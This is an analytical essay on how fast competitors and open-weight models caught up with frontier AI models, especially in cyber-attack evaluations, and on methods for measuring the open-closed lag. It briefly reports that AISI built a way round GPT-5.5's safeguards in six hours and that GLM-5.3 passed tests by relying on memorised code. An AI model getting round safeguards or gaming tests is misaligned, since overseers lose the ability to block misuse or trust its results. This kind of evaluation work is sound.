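The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in two ways. In the first, called capture the flag, a model must break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text. The tasks have four levels of difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025.

The second test, called The Last Ones, is the simulated attack on a company's network that AISI and CAISI later gave to Kimi K3. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

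AISI then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same tests, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. AISI dates both models' results to April, so they were at most 23 days apart. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Test | Mythos Preview, first version tested | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer version |
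|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% | – |
| The Last Ones, full runs | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 (3 of 10 in the May report) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, full runs | 0 | 0 | 3 of 10 |

Cooling Tower is a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before.

The difference of 2.8 points on expert tasks is within the margin of error, and AISI originally reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview, slightly above GPT-5.5's. The full runs are even less informative. With ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and two successes with about 6% to 51%. These results therefore show that the two models were at a broadly similar level, but a substantial difference between them could easily have gone undetected.

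Anthropic's partners were using a stronger version of Mythos Preview than the first one AISI tested, and that stronger version was ahead of GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Several of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two models hid much of Mythos Preview's lead, because both models scored close to the maximum.

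OpenAI may have matched the stronger version by late June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June, 77 days after Anthropic's announcement, that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's modestly improved successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks. Given the problem with saturated benchmarks, this is weaker evidence of a match than a new set of simulated attacks would be.

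### Why the short lag points to parallel development

OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement. Training and testing a frontier model takes months, and Anthropic had published no method that might have shortened the work. OpenAI must have made nearly all the important decisions about GPT-5.5 before 7 April.

The two companies were also making similar progress. AISI and Anthropic both regard the new skills as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding. AISI also tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both rose well above this trend within weeks of each other, although AISI couldn't yet tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

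The announcement may still have encouraged OpenAI to develop GPT-5.5-Cyber further, because it showed that governments and large companies would take a cybersecurity model very seriously. No public evidence shows whether it did.

The Decoder concluded that Anthropic could perhaps have skipped the extra caution, and mentioned critics' suspicion that the company simply lacked the chips to serve more customers. Its conclusion is only partly right. GPT-5.5 shows that restricting Mythos Preview did not stop a rival with its own frontier model, but such a rival didn't need access. The restriction could only have slowed those who would have used Mythos Preview directly or trained on its outputs.

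### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models matter more for Anthropic's stated purpose than GPT-5.5 does, because a developer can monitor a hosted model like GPT-5.5 and block users who misuse it. But AISI took six hours to develop a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious request it tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

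In July, AISI published its first estimate of the open-weight lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases. The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

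The low end comes from 70 capture-the-flag tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, gives the gap as 4.3 months. CAISI also found the two models similar in its own cybersecurity tests. The high end comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

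The closed models in these comparisons all predate Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that the results didn't predict whether open-weight developers could repeat its jump. Three later models provide some evidence.

In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to CAISI (2026). By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed it, the best in seven of ten attempts. K3 was much further behind at developing exploits. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws, the leading models achieved the most serious outcome on an average of 20 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none.

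Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and initially gave only selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Its weights were public by mid-September. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". If so, open-weight models lagged Mythos Preview by a little over five months.

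Epoch AI's index gives a less dramatic result. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October that GLM-5.3 matched the score the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 probably came close to Mythos Preview without matching it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in drawing attention to the risks of Z.ai's models, but its tests measured exploit development more directly than a broad index does.

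Moonshot released the clearest match, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and made it downloadable in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated attacks with stronger defences than in earlier tests. Neither completed AISI's hardest simulation. Mythos 5 was slightly better than Mythos Preview, so people outside the restricted group could download a model about as capable as Mythos Preview some seven months after the April announcement.

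Moonshot had tried to prevent this. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. If the skills come largely from general coding ability, as AISI and Anthropic believe, removing that data would only partly reduce them.

| Open-weight model | Test | Level with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
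| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | The closed frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, three new simulations | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 months to release, 5 to weights |

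A separate Lyptus Research study using 291 tasks put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The estimates agree fairly well given how different the tests are, but they all measure the gap between models, not how much any developer learned from Anthropic's announcement.

A few months is a large difference in ability when progress is this fast. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that the leaders can handle tasks longer by a factor of

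$$2^{4/4.7} \approx 1.8 \quad \text{to} \quad 2^{7/4.7} \approx 2.8$$

### Why long attacks show a larger gap

A model can know nearly as much about security as the leader and still do much worse on a long attack, because one mistake it can't recover from ends the attempt. Suppose a simulated attack has 32 equally difficult steps. A model that gets through each step 96% of the time completes the whole attack in about 27% of attempts, while one that succeeds 93% of the time completes it in about 10%:

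$$0.96^{32} \approx 0.27, \qquad 0.93^{32} \approx 0.10$$

On a test of single steps, the two models would look almost the same. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can often retry them, so this is only an illustration. But it fits the findings of the security company Irregular, whose *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap less to basic knowledge than to the reliability and efficiency needed to keep a long operation going after setbacks.

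AISI is more cautious and treats the larger lag on simulations as weaker evidence, partly because it has far fewer simulations than narrow tasks. Also, when a model stalls partway through a simulation, its progress doesn't show whether it lacked the security skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

Narrow tests can also make followers look closer than they are. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks on every attempt, so those tasks could no longer measure how much better it was than another model that completed them. Another problem is that models can use code they remember from training. Irregular added flaws to open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular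 has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it isn't clear that this favours followers, but it makes such scores a poor guide to how well a model would handle unfamiliar software.

GLM-5.3's launch results show how much the choice of test matters. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives its scores beside those of Mythos 5:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
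|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit (developing exploits) | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

Someone who looked only at CyberGym would conclude that Z.ai had caught up completely. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at exploits. This is possible, since a model trained on another model's outputs may not learn skills that rarely appear in them. But US agencies have also accused Z.ai of distillation, and by Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored far higher on ExploitBench a month later than the 32% CAISI measured for K3.

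### Could smaller models already do this?

If widely available models could already do what Mythos Preview did, restricting it would have achieved little. AISLE, a startup that sells AI security tools, found that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well but needed more scaffolding (instructions and software that guide a model through the work).

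This is fairly convincing for finding flaws. Maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. However, recognising a flaw that has already been found is easier than searching millions of lines of code for it. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

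The claim is much weaker for exploits. Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploit writing, and Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview often produced the most serious kind of exploit, which earlier models rarely did. An attacker has to both find a flaw and write an exploit for it, while a defender can fix the flaw without writing one. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore withheld an ability that small models couldn't yet provide, even if defenders could have found many of the same flaws without it.

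### Did the restricted months help defenders?

Anthropic says Glasswing participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI, using public records from 21 notable organisations, counted 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks.

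It is hard to say how much of this required Mythos Preview. Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of usage, and the partners were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. A partner could test this by running an older model and Mythos Preview on the same code at the same cost and comparing the serious flaws each one found.

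A discovered flaw also remains dangerous until users install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for Firefox flaws after developers had fixed them but before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The number of flaws found by September is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the software had become.

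Still, the restriction probably helped somewhat. Partners had five to seven months, plus their weeks of early use, before anyone could download a comparable model, and they evidently used the time to look for flaws. Their lead was much shorter over attackers willing to use a hosted model and try to evade its safeguards, because GPT-5.5 became generally available within weeks. Epoch AI notes that no cybersecurity catastrophe followed. Although GPT-5.5 was weaker than the partners' version of Mythos Preview, this makes it less likely that the restriction prevented an immediate disaster. It is still largely unclear how many smaller attacks the restriction may have prevented.

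## How large the gap is across all models

The cases so far each followed one or two releases. Several researchers have measured the gap across many models, usually by estimating how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which people can use only through hosted access. Their estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers use different tests and count the time differently.

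### Measuring with a combined index

Benchmarks wear out quickly. Once the best models get nearly everything right, testers move on to harder questions, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 have usually taken few of the same tests. A combined index gets around this by treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. CAISI (2026) uses a simple version, in which the probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ depends only on the model's capability $\theta_i$ and the task's difficulty $\delta_j$:

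$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. Software finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. We can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models took both tests.

Epoch AI's version is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which also allows for scores rising faster with capability on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The units are arbitrary and the scale has no maximum, so a gap in points means little until it is converted into time.

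Researchers convert a gap in scores into a gap in time by looking up when closed models reached the open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the ECI. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November. Closed models had passed K2.6's score about five months before its release.

That comparison ignores the large uncertainty in the scores. K2.6's range is roughly 148 to 159 and Gemini 3 Pro's is 151 to 161, so K2.6 could be the better model. Epoch AI accounts for this by recalculating the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations, a low threshold that favors open models.

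### Measuring with score thresholds

*How far behind are open models?* (2026), by Håvard Ihle and colleagues, measures the gap on 17 individual benchmarks instead of using an index. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing the same one. For example, R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview. The study includes about 110 such measurements.

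This method is easy to understand, but it works only if each benchmark has results for every important model, and few do. Ihle and colleagues dropped any measurement that a missing model would probably have changed much. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make these judgements and then overruled some of them, always to keep more data.

The threshold method also tends to give longer lags than an index does. An index uses only the highest level an open model reaches, while the threshold method counts every threshold that the model is the first open model to cross, including low ones that closed models may have passed long ago. For example, one of the lags measured for Kimi K2.5, on the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, is about ten months, although Ihle and colleagues say the model itself was less than ten months behind.

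### Results since 2024

Epoch AI published its first study of the gap between open and closed models in November 2024. It compared the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. Ben Cottier, who led the study, told TIME that the best open models matched closed ones "with a lag of about one year".

In October 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI to estimate that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months), which it reported as about three months. The average gap in score was 7 points. In May 2026, it estimated that the gap had averaged four months and 8 points (7 to 11) so far that year, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

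The October 2025 average also covers 2023 and 2024, for which the 2024 study found a one-year gap. The two studies disagree about those years, so the three results don't show that the gap shrank from twelve months to three and then began to grow. The disagreement is clearest for Llama 3.1 405B. The 2024 study matched it with the first version of GPT-4, which was then 16 months old. On the ECI, it was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released 33 days earlier, so the gap had briefly closed.

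The rise from three months to four is too small to mean much, since four months is well inside the October interval. Epoch AI also switched from averaging over capability levels in October to averaging over days in May, which tends to give a higher figure.

Other estimates from 2026 are mostly longer. Ihle and colleagues, publishing in the same week as Epoch AI's May update, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Tests of single skills give comparable figures. The lag was four to seven months in cybersecurity, and Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about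 photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

The gap is shortest in the most recent estimates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind at release |
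|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

These lags are all measured to the date the weights became public. Moonshot had already offered hosted access to K3.1 Pro in October, so Moonshot matched the closed model somewhat sooner than the table suggests. People without a server of specialised chips wait much longer for a model they can run themselves. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card reached frontier performance within about a year.

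### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro was both 64 and 93 days behind

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on 1 September. On 3 December, Raschka put the same model 93 days behind. Its score hadn't changed, and neither had the date on which Fable 5.1 reached that level. Another 29 days had passed, and no open-weight model had beaten 337 in that time. (Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, but it scored only 323.)

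In symbols, let $S(t)$ be the best open-weight score on date $t$, and $T(s)$ the date when a closed model first reached score $s$. Then

$$\text{lag}(t) = t - T(S(t))$$

Between open releases, $S(t)$ stays the same and the lag grows by one day per day. The lag drops when someone releases a better open model. If nobody does by December 31, the lag will be 121 days on that date.

How researchers average over this pattern matters. Suppose a better open model comes out every 60 days and is always 64 days behind when it appears. The lag then rises from 64 days to 124 before each new release, and the daily average is

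$$64 + \frac{60}{2} = 94 \text{ days}$$

Measuring the lag only on release days gives about two months here, while averaging it over every day gives about three. Epoch AI's May 2026 study used daily averages, and Raschka's table uses release days.

All of these measures are versions of the calendar lag, so they are *backward-looking* and show how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open one. People planning ahead usually want a *forward-looking* measure, which is how long open models will take to match today's best closed one. On 1 September, this lag was unknown for Fable 5.1. It turned out to be 64 days, but that became known only on 4 November. By 3 December, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, and its forward-looking lag was still unknown because no open-weight model had reached that level.

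The same 64-day gap can thus go on a chart in September, when it opened, or in November, when it closed. Ihle and colleagues used the closing date because using the opening date would always make the gap seem to be shrinking. The most recent part of the chart would include only the gaps that open models had closed quickly, since the slow ones would still be open.

The gap in points is better than a backward-looking lag for noticing that a leader has just pulled ahead. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the best closed model moved 31 points ahead of K3.1 Pro, but the lag in days didn't jump, because it depends only on when closed models passed 337.

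### The same model on different tests

Much of the disagreement between estimates remains even for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another Artificial Analysis index to measure the lag of every open-weight model that set a new record. Its results for two of these models differ greatly from CAISI's.

| Open-weight model | Tests | Level with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
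| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's selection | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's selection | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it didn't pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one day before DeepSeek released V4 Pro. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The odds therefore differed by a factor of

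$$10^{(1260 - 800)/400} \approx 14$$

Nearly all of that difference came from a few tests:

| Test | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | Yes | 32% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Partly private | 46% | 79% |
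| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 78% |

### Training towards public tests

The usual explanation for this pattern is that open-weight developers train towards public benchmarks. This doesn't require cheating. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble those in a benchmark. Its model then improves more on that benchmark than on real work. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for daily use, partly because of the better products around it.

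Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, also thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks, because they want to appear close behind the leaders. But he says it would be wrong to attribute their success to this, because their models are genuinely strong. The models are very far behind on a few unusual tests, such as ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML (a set of unfamiliar machine-learning problems), but unexpectedly good on many other obscure ones.

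Lambert also describes a way to catch up that depends little on what leaders disclose. Specialist companies build practice tasks for reinforcement learning and sell them to the leading US laboratories at very high prices. Followers, often in China, buy the same tasks later at a steep discount. This lets them keep up on any skill that the tasks for sale cover, but they are more likely to fall behind on specialised work such as accounting or law, where the data is more private.

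Training towards the test probably explains only part of why private benchmarks show longer lags than public ones. In CAISI's results, the public tests with small gaps are mostly ones on which every good model scores above 90%, which leaves little room for a large gap. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public and hard, and V4 Pro did as badly on it as on the private tests. Private benchmarks may give longer lags partly because models haven't yet solved them.

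Some private benchmarks also favour closed models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and has access to most of them. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its test puzzles off the public internet, but has to send them to Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers to test a closed model. Ihle and colleagues note that any resulting advantage would make closed models cross thresholds earlier, which would overstate the gap. The gap of eight to ten months on private tests may therefore be somewhat too high.

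### Hosting, luck and unreleased models

Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese open-weight models through other hosting companies instead of the developers' own servers. Those companies sometimes set a model up slightly wrong, which lowers its scores in ways that are hard to detect. This would exaggerate the gap, especially on private tests. Small choices affect scores even when the setup is correct. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on maths tests without the instructions Z.ai had supplied.

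Poor hosting can't explain CAISI's results, however. CAISI downloaded the weights of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, ran them on its own cloud servers, and checked its setup by reproducing some of the developers' published scores. It still found V4 Pro eight months behind. Rerunning all the open models this way would show how much the private-benchmark lag shrinks.

The threshold method has a further problem with luck. Scores vary a little from run to run, so the first model over a threshold is often one that did unusually well that day. If testers try more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances to be lucky. Suppose the threshold is 50% and every model's true score is 48%, with random variation of two points (one standard deviation). Each model then has about a 16% chance of reaching 50%. If testers run ten closed models and two open ones, the chances that at least one from each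 group does so are

$$1 - 0.84^{10} \approx 83\%, \qquad 1 - 0.84^{2} \approx 29\%$$

The two groups are equally good, but the closed one will usually cross a score threshold first. Epoch AI's 5% rule has the opposite effect, making the measured lag shorter. The four-month lag in the May 2026 study would be six months if an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one to count as caught up.

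All the series also leave out unreleased models, which makes the gap look too small. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, it took 114 days to release Claude Fable 5 to the public. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after that release. Counted from the end of Anthropic's training, the lag would be 289 days, or more than nine months. Open-weight developers also spend time testing before release, so the gap between the dates when training finished is probably smaller.

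These errors don't fully cancel out, but a reasonable estimate for 2026 is that open-weight models were three to six months behind publicly available closed models on familiar tasks and probably six to nine months behind on unfamiliar ones. K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap late in the year, but the evidence for that across many skills comes from a single index of benchmarks.

### Is the gap growing or shrinking?

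The series differ even more on the trend. Ihle and colleagues found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. This pattern appears on both the public and the private benchmarks, which share no tests, so it is unlikely to be caused by one or two unusual tests. But yaroslavvb found the widest gap, 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and gaps of only about 2 to 3.5 months by June 2026.

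Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, written in June, found almost no trend. Averaged over 18 measures, the lag stayed just under five months for the whole period. That average hides large differences, because open models went from 15 months behind in coding to one or two, while the lag in most other areas grew moderately. (The date in the title comes from extrapolating a different measure. On that day, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind.)

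DeepSeek's R1 came out 25 days after V3, so one series has its widest gap at almost the same time as the other has its narrowest. Part of this conflict comes from judging old models by new tests. The index that yaroslavvb used scores every model on today's hard benchmarks, which include long reasoning problems and work in a computer terminal. V3 had little training for either, and it scored level with Claude 3 Opus, which was then almost ten months old. On Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, which date from V3's own period, it matched GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

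Cloutier and colleagues think it is a mistake to fit a single trend line. In their account, a leader opens a new gap whenever it finds a new way to improve models, and followers then close it. They divide the period since 2022 into three eras and estimate that followers took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. By their count, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. They judged the first version of R1 still well short of it, so they used the May 2025 version instead. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, the first model of the latest era, in 4.8 months.

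The idea of cycles fits the evidence well, but the halving is much less certain because it rests on three eras and depends on which closed model starts each one. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which beat Opus 4.5 on the same tests.

### Why these series don't measure the effect of disclosure

All of these studies sort followers by what they release, without also sorting leaders by what they disclose. The results therefore can't show how much longer followers would have taken to catch up if the leaders had disclosed less.

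The series also leave out the fastest followers if those keep their weights private. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within weeks, but that didn't count towards the open-closed gap. In April 2026, Meta released a closed model, Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on the ECI, a level closed models had first passed about two months earlier. The open model Kimi K2.6 came out 12 days after Muse Spark and was about five months behind by the same measure. The scores are uncertain enough that the difference between the two lags could be smaller, but the open-closed gap isn't the time it takes for any competitor, open or closed, to catch up.

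The gap between open-weight developers is another reason not to attribute too much to disclosure. Amazon and Moonshot could read the same papers and announcements from the leaders, but Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and Amazon's Ergo was 175. That difference must come mainly from factors specific to the developers, such as their skill, how much compute they put into the model, when they started, and perhaps how much they trained on rivals' outputs.

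The same calculations could in principle help measure the effect of disclosure. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* (2026) already uses the ECI to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, so the method isn't limited to comparing open and closed models. A researcher could record what the developer of each leading model disclosed and check whether followers caught up sooner with the better-documented models. But disclosure has varied very little among leading models. Since GPT-4, the developers of nearly all of them have provided hosted access but not a full description of the method. The developers that publish the most, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, have usually been behind, so their papers rarely describe a capability that the leaders don't already have.

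## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The cases show no simple link between how much a leader disclosed and how long others took to catch up. The times in the table run from the leader's first public disclosure to another developer's first model at roughly the same level, whatever method that developer used.

| System | What the developer disclosed | First closed match | First open-weight match | Apparent main obstacle |
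|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Paper, weights in stages | Under 6 months, exact dates unknown | 6 months | Compute |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Detailed paper, hosted access | 12–19 months | 23–33 months | Compute, and doubt that the model was worth its cost |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Blind-test results and a talk, then paper, code and weights after 7 months | 5.5 months (partial match) | None before DeepMind released its own weights | Details of the design |
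| LLaMA (2023) | Paper, weights for researchers (leaked after a week) | Already level or ahead | 2–3 months | Compute |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Test results, hosted access | 9–12 months | 16–21 months | Compute |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Detailed paper, limited hosted access | None known | 4–6 months | Turning the paper into working software |
| o1-preview (2024) | Test results, samples of reasoning, hosted access | 2–3 months | 2.5–4 months | Finding the training method |
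| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Paper, weights | Already level | 1.5 months, by Alibaba's account | Details missing from the paper |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Test results, restricted access | Under 1 month, or 2.5 for the stronger version | 5–7 months | General coding and reasoning ability |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Hosted access, then weights and a technical report | Already ahead | Not yet clear | Compute |

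The time others took to match a model fits its training cost better than it fits whether the method was published. Others took longest to match GPT-3, even though OpenAI described how it built GPT-3 and not how it built GPT-4 or o1. A training run cost tens of thousands of dollars for GPT-2 and AlphaFold 2, and about $300,000 for the step from DeepSeek's base model to R1. Others matched each of these within six months. GPT-3 and GPT-4 cost millions, and weights for comparable models took at least 16 months to appear. Mythos Preview is the exception, since OpenAI matched it within weeks although it was presumably very expensive.

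### Other explanations for the lags

At least six things besides disclosure could have produced these numbers:

- Parallel development makes a lag look short even if the disclosure contributed nothing. OpenAI had almost finished GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.
- A shortage of compute keeps a follower waiting, however much the leader publishes.
- Falling costs shorten the longer lags. At the rate Karpathy found for GPT-2, about 2.5-fold a year, a training run becomes 5.8 times cheaper over 23 months but only 1.2 times cheaper over 76 days.
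- Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, as GPT-3's developers did when they founded Anthropic.
- Publicity persuades executives and investors to pay for a competing project. ChatGPT probably did more of this than any technical paper.
- The choice of famous cases distorts the sample. A system often becomes famous because it surprised other developers, which tends to happen when the leader is unusually far ahead. Followers become famous for being fast or cheap, as Alpaca and R1 did. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

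Ten systems are too few to tell six explanations apart. Measurements across many models put open-weight models a few months behind the frontier in 2026. These measurements avoid some of the bias towards famous cases, but they can't isolate the effect of disclosure either.

### Does a published method shorten the lag?

AlphaFold 3 provides the best evidence that a paper helps others replicate a model. Boltz-1's developers rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from the paper's supplement before they changed anything, so the paper clearly contributed to their work. The AlphaFold 2 talk alone led to a clearly less accurate model after five and a half months, while the AlphaFold 3 paper led to near matches in four to six. The fuller description seems to have improved the copies more than it sped them up, although the later groups also had OpenFold's software and data.

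GPT-2 and R1 also support the claim. Students with no similar project of their own used the papers to replicate GPT-2 and to get a small version of R1's method working. Publishing a method may therefore do more to increase the number of groups that can replicate a capability than to speed up the fastest group.

Rivals matched GPT-4, o1-preview and Mythos Preview without a published method, which counts against the claim. However, this shows only that they didn't need one. A fuller account from OpenAI could still have spared DeepSeek some failed experiments.

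The only numerical estimate for well-funded rivals is Cottier's very uncertain guess that GPT-3's disclosure sped up Google and DeepMind by six months. That estimate includes the effect of the news of the result as well as the effect of the method. A published method probably shortens the lag, mainly for followers who have enough compute and aren't already working on the same thing.

### Does hosted access shorten it?

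Training on a stronger model's outputs can improve a weaker one, as Alpaca and the distillation experiments showed. If Anthropic identified the traffic correctly, the accused Chinese developers sent Claude millions of requests, so they probably found the answers useful. None of this shows how many months a strong developer saves by training on such outputs.

AlphaFold 3 is a counterexample, because other developers matched it quickly even though its server was too limited to supply much training data. But they had a published method and public experimental data, and developers trying to match a language model usually have neither.

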